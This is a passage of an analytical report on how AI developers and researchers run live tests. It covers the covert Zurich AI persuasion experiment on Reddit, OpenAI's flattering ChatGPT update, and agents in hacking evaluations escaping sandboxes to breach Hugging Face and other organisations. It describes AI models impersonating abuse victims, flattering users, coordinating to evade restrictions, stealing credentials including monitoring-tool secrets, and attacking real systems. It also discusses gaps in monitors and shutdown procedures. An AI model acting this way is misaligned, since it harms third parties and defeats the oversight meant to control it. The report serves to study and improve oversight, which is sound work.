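| Human members | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The accounts replied to 1,061 posts, but the researchers analysed only 478 because they dropped posts that had since disappeared from the forum. The people who wrote the other 583 were also part of the experiment. The profiling was the most intrusive part of the design, but it brought no clear benefit, since the intervals with and without it overlap almost entirely. Swissinfo reported that Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling.

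In comments listed by the forum's volunteer moderators in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the AI also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The instructions to the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

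The university told 404 Media that its ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging". The committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting it again.

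The Zurich researchers told the forum's moderators that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone who had not agreed. Researchers can't tell from a copy whether the person who wrote a post would have changed their mind, so the Zurich team had a reason to want a live test, but much less reason to let the AI invent a history of sexual abuse. The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish its results.

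OpenAI's April 2025 trial of the flattering ChatGPT update involved no such deception, but the company did not announce the update, because it expected the change to be subtle. Chatbot users generally expect changes, but a user who asked for advice about a marriage or a medication had no way of knowing that an update had made the answers more approving. OpenAI later said it would announce even subtle updates and add an opt-in testing phase.

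### "Users accepted the terms"

The Facebook researchers' claim about consent can be turned into a general argument:

1. Everyone in the test accepted the terms of service.
2. The terms allow the company to run tests.
3. Accepting terms that allow tests in general is consent to this one.
4. The test affects nobody else.
5. The company therefore needs no further consent.

People normally have to accept terms before they open an account. Sometimes another party accepts the terms for them, such as an employer or a school that buys software for its pupils.

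The terms may allow the test or prohibit it, depending on their wording. Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, said the Zurich experiment broke the site's user agreement, and the forum had its own rule against undisclosed AI. Members who had read all the rules would therefore have had more reason than others to think they were arguing with a person.

The weakest step in treating accepted terms as consent is the one from general terms to a particular test. Terms that someone accepted in 2019 can't inform them about a risk that appeared in 2025, and many people don't know what kinds of experiment take place. Straub, Burton and colleagues (2024), in *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments*, surveyed 499 American users of Facebook, X or Reddit. Asked which methods academics had used in experiments, 66.3% of respondents picked fake accounts, 51.8% private messages and 42.9% public posts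 on users' profiles. Academics have used all three. Respondents also rated how much nine features of a study affected their level of concern. The feature most often rated extremely important, by 38.3% of respondents, was whether participants knew about the study. The survey was about academic research, and people may expect less from a company, but it gives little support to the idea that accepting terms shows informed agreement.

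Few users would want to sign a form whenever a company tries a shorter greeting, so accepting the terms of service can reasonably cover the kinds of changes people expect, with faults they would notice and could easily put up with. It can't cover a test of their mood or a hidden attempt to change their politics, because many people would refuse if asked.

### The case against asking every time

A better defence of testing without consent does not depend on the terms. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 people. In one study, participants read about a hospital director who wants to reduce infections by reminding doctors of standard safety precautions. One group read that the director has the precautions printed on every doctor's badge, another that the director has a poster put up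 in every treatment room, and a third that the director randomly assigns patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster, to see which works better. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means very appropriate, participants rated the badge 3.93 on average, the poster 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

Meyer and her colleagues examined the reasons people gave for their judgments in four of their experiments. Among those who judged a test, 18% complained that nobody had asked or told the people in it. Fewer than 1% made that complaint about a policy for everyone, although nobody had asked those people either. Doctors and other healthcare workers also generally preferred an untested policy to an experiment.

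The objection that an A/B test violates users' autonomy looks misplaced when it comes from someone who would accept the company sending the same update to everyone without asking. The full release exposes every user, while a test on half of them exposes fewer people and shows which version is better. The education company Pearson drew criticism in 2018 for testing encouraging messages in its teaching software on students who did not know about the experiment. As Meyer and colleagues point out, students who saw no messages attempted more problems, so without the test Pearson might have given everyone the worse version.

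Other researchers dispute that people dislike experiments as such. In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) report that the effect disappeared in the seven scenarios they checked after they corrected a statistical problem. The problem arises, for example, when half of the participants rate the badge 5 and the poster 3, and the other half do the reverse. Each policy then averages 4, but if everyone rates the experiment by the option they like less, the experiment averages 3 even though nobody minds experiments.

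In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) asked 1,955 people to rate two policies and a test comparing them. In four of five scenarios, all but the one about the design of self-driving cars, the test scored lower on average than the policy each person liked less. Overall, 24% of participants objected to the test but to neither policy, while 37% ranked the test as the best of the three options.

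Mazar and colleagues later reproduced the original finding but did not find it consistently in six altered versions. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the team had changed too many things at once to tell why. Experiment aversion therefore seems real for a sizeable minority of people, and it varies with the scenario and how researchers present it.

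However, people can remove the inconsistency either by accepting the test or by demanding a say over the full release as well. Meyer and colleagues themselves call it "often perfectly reasonable" to insist on consent before anyone imposes an untested policy. Their argument also applies only to cases in which people would accept either option and neither seems clearly better.

That argument does not apply to the Zurich experiment, because few people would accept a forum on which any reply might come from a machine posing as a rape survivor. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* makes a similar distinction. It describes the risk of ordinary A/B tests on social media as usually minimal, but recommends that researchers run deceptive or manipulative ones on a site they control, where they can obtain consent or debrief people afterwards.

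The argument is also weaker when some users are much more vulnerable than others. Hiding a few cheerful posts may be trivial for most people but harmful to someone who is suicidal. An average rating of "appropriate" from healthy survey participants does not show whether that person should be in the test.

A new AI model also carries untested risks. By contrast, the badge and the poster listed precautions that were already standard, and the drugs in another of Meyer's scenarios had regulatory approval. Meyer's reasoning favours a small test over a full release, but the company can also keep the old version while it looks for volunteers.

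Meyer and colleagues note that people who volunteer for experiments may be more enthusiastic about research and less typical of the population. Someone in a mental health crisis is unlikely to join a testing programme, so a trial with only volunteers could miss the people an update endangers most. It is sensible to test a risky update first on volunteers and then on a small sample of ordinary users who are told about the test and can easily switch back. For a minor change, a general notice and an opt-out should be enough.

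### People with no relation to the test

Live tests of AI agents can affect people who never accepted the terms. A plumber who gets an email from an agent on trial asking for a quote may not realise that a machine wrote it, and could spend twenty minutes on a reply that nobody needs. A pedestrian near a car running trial software has no time to refuse and may not know that the car is unusual. The owner of a website learns of an agent's visit from the server logs, if at all.

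The developer often can't ask people outside the test for consent, because it doesn't know in advance who they will be. An agent chooses whom to contact as it works, and a self-driving car passes whoever happens to be on the street. These people also can't withdraw as easily as users, who can close their accounts. A pedestrian would have to stay off the road to avoid the car.

Even if the Common Rule bound companies, it might not protect people outside the test. It covers human subjects, roughly the living people about whom a researcher collects information, and a plumber whose time an agent wastes may not count as one. The problem is older than AI agents, and HHS's *Common Rule Departments and Agencies* lists a 2021 workshop on third-party research risks. The European Union's AI Act requires informed consent for some real-world tests, but only from the people who take part.

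Some third parties have given limited permission. A business that publishes an email address invites enquiries, though presumably only genuine ones. The owner of a public website invites people to read it, but not to submit false forms or create fake accounts. A paywall or login page is closer to a refusal, and Claude got around limits of this kind in the cases Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. The pedestrian has given no permission and could suffer the worst injury of the three.

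### What could stand in for consent

The closest substitute for consent from people outside the test is permission from whoever runs the system being tested on. Before a security firm tries to break into a client's network, the client agrees in writing which machines the firm may attack. A developer testing a shopping agent could likewise recruit 50 shops and limit the agent to their websites.

The r/ChangeMyView moderators want researchers to get their explicit permission before any study that interacts with members. *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (Retraction Watch, 2025) reports one moderator saying that the forum is happy to help researchers who ask beforehand. The moderators also wrote that they would have turned the Zurich team down, but a likely refusal is a reason to ask and doesn't excuse staying silent. Moderators can't consent for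 the forum's four million members, but they know what those members expect. The university's ethics committee has said it will coordinate with online communities before such experiments in future.

Developers can't ask permission from people they can't identify, so they have to protect them mainly by limiting the test's scope. An agent has few ways to trouble strangers if it can open only approved sites, can't submit forms, and can send emails only to inboxes that the developer controls. Developers can keep a car on a closed track until its software has reliably handled dummies in the road. For an agent, the limits have to be technical because it may not follow instructions, as OpenAI found when its long-running model published its contest entry. Narrow scope makes a test less realistic, but recruiting consenting sites would recover some of that realism.

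Notifying people is easier than getting their consent, but it achieves less. An email can open with a notice that an AI system on trial wrote it and include the address of a person who will answer complaints. An agent can identify itself to the websites it visits so that their owners can block it. These measures don't let people refuse the first contact, but they make it easier to refuse the next one. People may treat an AI system differently if it is labelled, which is why the Zurich researchers hid theirs. This matters when the aim is to study covert persuasion, but a company that intends to label its finished product loses little by labelling the trial as well.

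Compensation comes after the harm and reaches only people who know they were harmed. Two of the organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered could not have claimed anything until Anthropic told them. A developer could set money aside before a test, tell everyone it finds that the agent has affected, and pay for lost time and repairs without requiring proof of fault. That would be fair to a maintainer who lost an afternoon to an agent's spam, but it would not justify testing a car on the road when it might well hit someone. If a developer can't reduce the risk to strangers to about that of receiving an unwanted email, it should not run the test where they can be hurt.

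## Checks inside the company that runs the test

Usually only a company's own staff can stop a test that becomes too risky for people outside it, because nobody else knows the test is running. Someone has to approve the test, monitor it, stop it if necessary and decide whether it may restart. Different people may hold these four powers. For example, an engineer may see an alert but lack the authority to stop the test, and researchers may restart a test two days after a security team stopped it.

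It also matters whether the person who holds a power benefits if the test continues. Researchers need results, product managers have launch dates to meet, and executives answer to investors. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were both aiming for potentially record-breaking share offerings. An on-call engineer gains little from any one test but may still lean towards letting it run, because stopping an expensive experiment over a false alarm means having to explain the decision to colleagues. Monitoring software isn't subject to these incentives, but managers who want results decide which tests it covers.

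### Who approves a test

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for the company's most advanced models. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. This leaves the decision to the people under the most commercial pressure. The committee has no launch dates to meet, but it depends on the company for information.

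These rules mostly concern release. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" danger threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, but it requires safeguards during development only at the next threshold, "Critical". One of OpenAI's two best-documented failures involved a research prototype, and a prototype may never need this approval if it stays below Critical and nobody plans to release it. The other involved a personality update, and a routine update to ChatGPT's personality may not need approval either, because flattery is not among the severe risks that the framework covers.

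### The flattering ChatGPT update

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree, for some time before it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, but its launch process included no test for it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and the evaluations for hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress. The update could therefore pass every required check even though it made the model more sycophantic.

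The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested users liked the new version. Staff also spend time talking to each new model before launch, in sessions the company calls "vibe checks". None of these testers explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. But some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI then had to decide whether some testers' unease was reason enough to hold back an update with good results. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. In its account, OpenAI wrote only that "we" decided, so it is unclear whether those testers had a vote.

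The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the model with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes helped make the model more flattering, and then used the same kind of ratings to judge the test. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, so the result could not show that the training had gone too far. The testers' unease deserved more weight because they were judging whether the model behaved as it should, rather than whether users approved of it.

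OpenAI handled the withdrawal of the update better than its approval. Late on the Sunday night, it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm while it prepared the full rollback. Having both a fast partial remedy and a slower complete one is sensible for any product with millions of users, because a rushed rollback can cause new faults.

OpenAI also added sycophancy to its evaluations and changed its launch rule. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can now block a launch, even if the A/B test looks good and the only evidence is a tester's judgement. This rule would have given the uneasy testers a better chance of stopping the April launch, though OpenAI did not say how many testers must object to block a launch or who can overrule them.

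### The Hugging Face incident

The first warnings came about six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent exchanged messages with others without permission, and agents reached the internet when they should not have | An internal team saw both, but no halt followed |
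| 27 June | A security tool detected suspicious activity inside the research network | Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents caused an outage of an internal software service | Security staff found that someone had gained administrator control of the service, and took it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resumed | Staff had repaired the weaknesses they knew of |
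| 8 July | Agents got around their isolation again | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI pointed to a hacking evaluation | Staff investigated and began to stop the evaluation |
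| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the breach | OpenAI told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly disclosed its role | The company began a review with outside advisers |

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face reported the attack to local police before it knew whose agents were responsible.

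The late-May sighting shows that watching a test is of little use if the observation does not reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' improvised communication or what it meant. They therefore treated the outage as a security fault, although it was also a sign that the agents were working together to get around their restrictions.

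On 27 June, people who could have acted did receive an alert and knew which evaluation had caused it, but the staff on call advised against stopping. OpenAI does not explain their reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains no account of what employees were thinking, and such an account would be most useful for this decision.

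One possible explanation is that an agent in a hacking evaluation is supposed to hack, so suspicious network activity can look like a sign that the test is working. The person on call has to judge whether the agent is attacking the right target, which is harder than recognising an attack. A stop rule in the evaluation's plan, requiring a halt whenever an agent touched a system outside the exercise, could have made this judgement somewhat easier, because staff would only have had to establish what the agent had touched.

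The restart on 7 July came two days after security staff discovered the takeover of the internal service. They had closed the weaknesses they knew about, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service. These software repairs were reasonable, but the agents still had the same unsolved tasks and the same tendency to look for a way out, and they were back on the internet within about a day. In its account of the repairs, OpenAI does not say who approved the restart or whether that person knew about the warnings of May and June.

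Stopping the agents was also slow and incomplete. The alert of 19 July came at 12:03, according to OpenAI's timeline. Less than three hours later, agents were reading 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. On 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model and closely related models, but they later found another version, which they shut down on 29 July. A company cannot be sure it has stopped a model unless it knows where every copy is running.

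### What an approval review could have found

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. These included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and ExploitGym's developers had suggested that some might be impossible. OpenAI also let some agents work on a task for much longer than it allows for customers. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93% came from the 198 unsolved ones, and agents that worked longer were more likely to join these discussions.

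A reviewer who saw the plan beforehand might have asked what a persistent agent would do with an impossible task. OpenAI had some reason to ask, since its long-running model had looked for ways out of the sandbox in the NanoGPT evaluation. OpenAI published that finding the same week it disclosed the break-in. The reviewer could have required a shorter time limit for tasks that no model had solved, or let the agents report, without losing marks, that a task seemed impossible.

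It would also have helped to ask which safeguards the test needed to switch off. OpenAI wanted to measure how well the models could hack, which is a good reason to remove a filter that refuses hacking requests but a weaker reason to remove the standing instructions that tell an agent to stay within bounds. After the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software set-up of its released product could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the exercise. They might also lower an agent's score on the intended task, but OpenAI could have run the test with and without them and compared the results.

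The argument for removing safeguards hardly applies to monitoring, because an agent can show its full hacking ability while being monitored. Before July, OpenAI already had software that checked its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes as it works, for signs of misconduct. It covered many of the company's most advanced training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not the evaluations that led to the break-in.

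OpenAI estimates that its monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is for the system as of late August, after the company had expanded it, so the July version might have done worse. It also assumes that people would have acted on the alert, which the staff on call on 27 June did not do. Even so, a day's warning would have been a large improvement, since OpenAI learned of the breach about a week after it happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

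### Pauses, compulsory monitoring and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that many other projects would remain paused until staff moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI was also cautious because it thought its upcoming Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities.

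The company also now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the break-in, uses tools. For models of Astra's class, the requirement covers all tool use. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring takes about 20% extra computing power. This gives research teams a reason to ask for exemptions, so it helps that the rule depends on a model's capability and not on how risky the team considers its own test.

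Under the 30-minute rule, OpenAI expects the people who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they cannot establish within half an hour that the alert is false. The company also aims to notify them within 30 minutes of the software flagging a problem, so even if it meets both targets, an agent could keep working for up to an hour after detection.

On 27 June the evaluation continued because nobody thought there was enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, an evaluation continues after an alert only if someone can show that the alert is a mistake, so a tired engineer who is unsure at night no longer has to argue for stopping against colleagues who want their results.

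An hour is short compared with the three days between the agents' return to the internet and their first break-in at Hugging Face, but it is long once an agent is inside someone's systems. On 11 July, an agent shared Hugging Face's internal credentials with the other agents 26 minutes after the credentials first leaked. OpenAI therefore wants severe alerts to trigger an automatic shutdown. It is also drawing up clearer rules on who can stop a run, who can approve a restart, and when staff must pass a concern to another team.

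*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI was introducing a new process for employees to report safety issues internally. Such a process could have helped the team that noticed the disallowed activity in May, if someone with the power to stop a run had read the team's report.

### The first test of the reforms

Zinner (2026), in *What Would It Take to Restart?*, describes a real incident under the new arrangements on 20 September. A research model was trying to identify the author of a blog post. Its training sandbox should have kept it off the internet, but it found a way to put questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

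The run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not. Staff were confused about whether it should have been stopped, and someone halted it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied, that was roughly two hours late. No serious harm seems to have followed, since most of the chatbot's answers were useless and the model failed at its task.

OpenAI had cut its detection time from days in July to minutes, and a person looked at the alert almost at once. However, it again failed to stop the problem after detecting it. Zinner notes that OpenAI's summary of its safety case, the written argument for why the run could go ahead, relied on the model being unable to reach the internet and on monitoring to catch it if it did. The summary did not cover what would happen after an alert.

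The monitoring had gaps as well. When a model reached an outside service and got nothing useful back, the software sometimes treated the attempt as a failure, even though the reply proved that the model was online. Another detector would have looked for this kind of traffic, but its settings excluded the environment used for the run. OpenAI had made monitoring compulsory in August, but this did not ensure that every detector covered every run.

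By November, OpenAI had tightened the controls further. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company said it now monitored all internal uses of its models that involve tools. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese report on the same announcement, adds that training now takes place offline, that work stops automatically if a model is found to have reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The 35 seconds do not include the time people take to work out whether to give the order, which accounted for most of the delay on 20 September.

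### Who decides on a restart

After the September incident, OpenAI paused all training, evaluation and other work in which its most capable models use tools. Although training had already penalised this behaviour, the company decided to begin a fresh run rather than resume training the model involved. It said that before starting the new run, it would confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out more red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the company's safeguards.

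This restart was much more demanding than the one on 7 July. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that month, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It described full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration.

OpenAI announced in October that it was resuming frontier training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company first had its strongest models attack the new defences. The models found ways to escape their virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been separate. It is far better to find such flaws in a deliberate exercise than to learn about them from another company. The findings suggest that the red-teaming was serious, and they also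 show that the first round of repairs would not have been enough.

Throughout this process, OpenAI set the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, is fairly comfortable with developers doing this. Zinner quotes him as saying that containment failures are engineering problems, and that a company whose systems are out of control should fix them before shipping products. He also thinks developers should spend much more on checking their work, and says Nvidia devotes about 80% of its effort to verification.

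Huang's advice about products would not have protected Hugging Face, because the main model in that attack was never going to be a product. The journalist Ezra Klein wants developers to be required to show that self-improving AI is safe before they pursue it. Zinner applies the same burden of proof to restarting after a failure, and asks whether outside auditors will see the evidence before the company decides whether to restart.

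Companies can also reach different conclusions about whether a pause is necessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. The two companies had different models and defences, so both could have been right. But each was judging a pause that would have cost it money.

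### Why the warnings did not stop either test

In both failures, someone inside the company noticed a problem before most of the harm occurred. The warning about ChatGPT was vague. It reached the people deciding on the launch, but they gave more weight to users' ratings. The two warnings before the Hugging Face break-in were much more specific. One did not reach the leaders who needed it, and the on-call staff who received the other did not think it justified stopping.

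These failures call for different remedies. Before the ChatGPT launch, the decision-makers already knew about the testers' unease, so better reporting would have made no difference. OpenAI's rule that a tester's judgement can block a launch deals with that problem. The rule would not have helped the research team whose observation never reached the right leaders, but better reporting would have.

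In both cases, however, the test continued by default, and anyone with doubts had to justify stopping it. OpenAI's training had also rewarded the behaviour that later caused trouble. It rewarded ChatGPT for pleasing users, and some of the research agents for solving tasks in ways OpenAI had not intended.

Such warnings may have been less clear at the time than they seem in hindsight. Testers probably have slight doubts about many updates that turn out to be fine, and security tools produce many false alarms. OpenAI would release very little if it stopped a launch over every doubt.

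The threshold for stopping an evaluation should depend on what a pause costs. Suppose that a pause costs $20,000 in idle computers and lost time, and that one alert in 100 is a real escape. Pausing after every alert then costs $2 million for each real escape, which is worth paying if pausing during a real escape prevents more than $2 million of damage. An agent that can break into other companies seems capable of doing more damage than that. But much of the damage would fall on those other companies, so a developer that counts only its own losses will pause too rarely.

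Delaying a personality update also does little harm. If OpenAI had spent another week finding out why the model felt wrong to its testers, the only effect on users would have been another week with the old version.

### The defence that the company corrected itself

OpenAI can reasonably say that it found both faults, admitted them and changed its procedures. It withdrew the ChatGPT update within days and published a detailed explanation. The programmer Simon Willison had called the company's first statement "relatively thin", but he welcomed the fuller account and compared it to a good report on a technical outage (Willison, 2025).

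The defence also has some force in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI's own security tool raised the alert on 19 July, and the company told Hugging Face within a day of finding the connection and told the public a day later. Whatever the law required it to report, it also published embarrassing facts that outsiders would have struggled to discover, including the decision of 27 June. It let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the agents' behaviour. The pauses delayed its research at considerable cost.

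But Hugging Face, not OpenAI, stopped the attack on its systems. It detected the intruders, shut them out and announced the breach three days before OpenAI's alert. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, OpenAI was still asking whether Hugging Face was a victim. Hugging Face's investigation also helped OpenAI confirm the connection, because the two companies could compare stolen credentials. A smaller organisation without a capable security team might not have noticed anything, and OpenAI would have had less evidence.

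Self-correction also doesn't help those already harmed. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences, and for the details of the attack so that others could study them.

Marcus Hutchins, a security expert quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, thought the July disclosure was a public relations announcement first and an admission second. The information in it is useful whatever the company's motive. A more practical problem is that a company investigating itself chooses what to leave out. According to Forlini, OpenAI's report omitted its staff's reasoning and the exact instructions it had given the agents.

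The defence also rests only on the faults that were discovered. When OpenAI searched its records after the break-in, it found a few other evaluations in which models had entered outside accounts using passwords exposed on the internet. The company deserves credit for searching, but its monitoring had not led anyone to these cases at the time.

OpenAI also did not apply the lesson of the ChatGPT update to its research in time. In 2025, it concluded that it should take its employees' doubts more seriously and wrote this into its process for launching models. A year later, its research evaluations still had no comparable rule for employees who saw an agent doing something it should not.

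### What employees said in November 2026

Staff at two leading developers have since expressed much broader doubts. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

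Researchers and other employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several felt executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. When Marks, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September, he gave a somewhat different account. He said that more senior employees were more concerned, and that companies carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors (Fortune, 2026). If he is right, replacing the people in charge would not help much, because their successors would face the same pressure.

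Mills's sources were anonymous, and worried employees are probably more willing than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so her article cannot show how common these views are. But her sources had seen or heard about test results that outsiders cannot see, and their account fits the incidents that the companies have disclosed.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests, and that it had already delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. It also rejected the idea that a model is safe as long as it stays inside the company. This matters because some people in the debate want to reserve future models for internal use, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also running inside a company.

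Both replies leave the decision to slow down with the company. They also depend on staff being able to see what a model is doing, but monitoring becomes less reliable as models learn to reason without writing down their thoughts, or to write down misleading reasoning. An employee who thinks a test should stop can use the internal reporting process, try to persuade the people in charge, or resign, as Marks did. The first two work only if someone with the power to stop the test agrees, and resigning removes an objector from the company without stopping the test.

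## Tests run by contractors and government evaluators

Developers often ask outsiders to build and run their hacking evaluations. Anthropic says that external partners offer more varied exercises than it could build alone and an independent view of its models. Under this arrangement, the developer and the evaluator each control only some of the means of preventing harm. The developer supplies the model and agrees to reduce its safeguards, and the evaluator builds the test environment. If that environment fails to contain the agent, the agent can reach systems that belong to a third party.

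### One contractor and four developers

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google used the open internet connection in Irregular's exercises to break into real organisations' systems. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) linked the first three companies' breaches in August. Irregular confirmed in September that all four companies' breaches were part of the same issue, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). The separate Hugging Face break-in did not involve Irregular.

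Constantin dates the breaches to May, but Anthropic's began earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered an outsider's system, and nobody noticed |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July |
| May | Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems |
| 23 July | Anthropic began to review old runs and stopped all its hacking evaluations |
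| 27 July | Anthropic told Irregular and the three affected organisations |
| Late July | Irregular told the developers concerned |
| 30 July | Anthropic told the public |
| By 11 August | The OpenAI and Meta incidents were public |
| 9 September | Anthropic reported the January incident |
| 18 September | Press reports carried Google's confirmation |

Internet access was therefore open in January and still open in May. The other three companies may have found out through Anthropic's review, since Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July and Irregular says it told the developers at about that time.

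A contractor with several clients can repeat the same mistake for all of them, but it also knows whom to warn once someone finds it. Irregular seems to have passed on the warning within days. Each developer then chose when to tell the public, and Google's confirmation came seven weeks after Anthropic's. Anyone who read the announcements separately could easily have thought the failures were unrelated.

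### Anthropic's search of its records

Anthropic's July review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation. Four of the six involved Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target and took data from it. In at least one of those runs, it also deleted a user's account. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's systems and stopped when it identified the target as real.

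Spot checks are a poor way to find cases this rare. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and a random 1% of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six.

The larger search also missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic's staff found in August while collecting records for METR. That set contained the January incident. According to Anthropic's September assessment, the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A small contractor could not run a search on this scale, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could either.

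### Who could have prevented the break-ins

Anthropic's reports are detailed enough to show what each party could have done.

| Precaution | Who could have taken it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Close the internet connection | Irregular, which built the environment | It was open in January and in May |
| Check that it was closed | Irregular or Anthropic | Neither knew it was open until July |
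| Choose a name for the fictional target that no real company uses | Irregular | A real company had nearly the same name |
| Tell the model what it may attack | Anthropic, which wrote the instructions | They set no limits on where the model could search |
| Let the model give up | Anthropic | In January, the command to end the task did not work, and the model tried to quit eight times |
| Watch the runs and intervene | Anthropic or Irregular | Nobody did, although each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours |
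| Notice the intruder | The owners of the systems | The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing |

All four incidents involved Irregular's open connection, but the January case shows that the contractor was not solely to blame. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to stop, and a fault in Anthropic's own software kept it running until it broke into someone else's machine.

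Two organisations are less likely than one to miss an open connection if they check separately. If each would overlook it one time in ten, both will overlook it only one time in 100. But if each assumes that the other has checked, nobody checks. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies, which suggests that something like this happened. It has said it will approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible, whatever the legal position. That is a sensible rule for a developer, which can refuse to hand over a model until it has tested the connection itself.

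### The UK AI Security Institute's evaluation

AISI had opened the internet connection in its tests on purpose. It ran seven models on a new simulated network and an existing one to compare the two networks. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July, all in 10 of the 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
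|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
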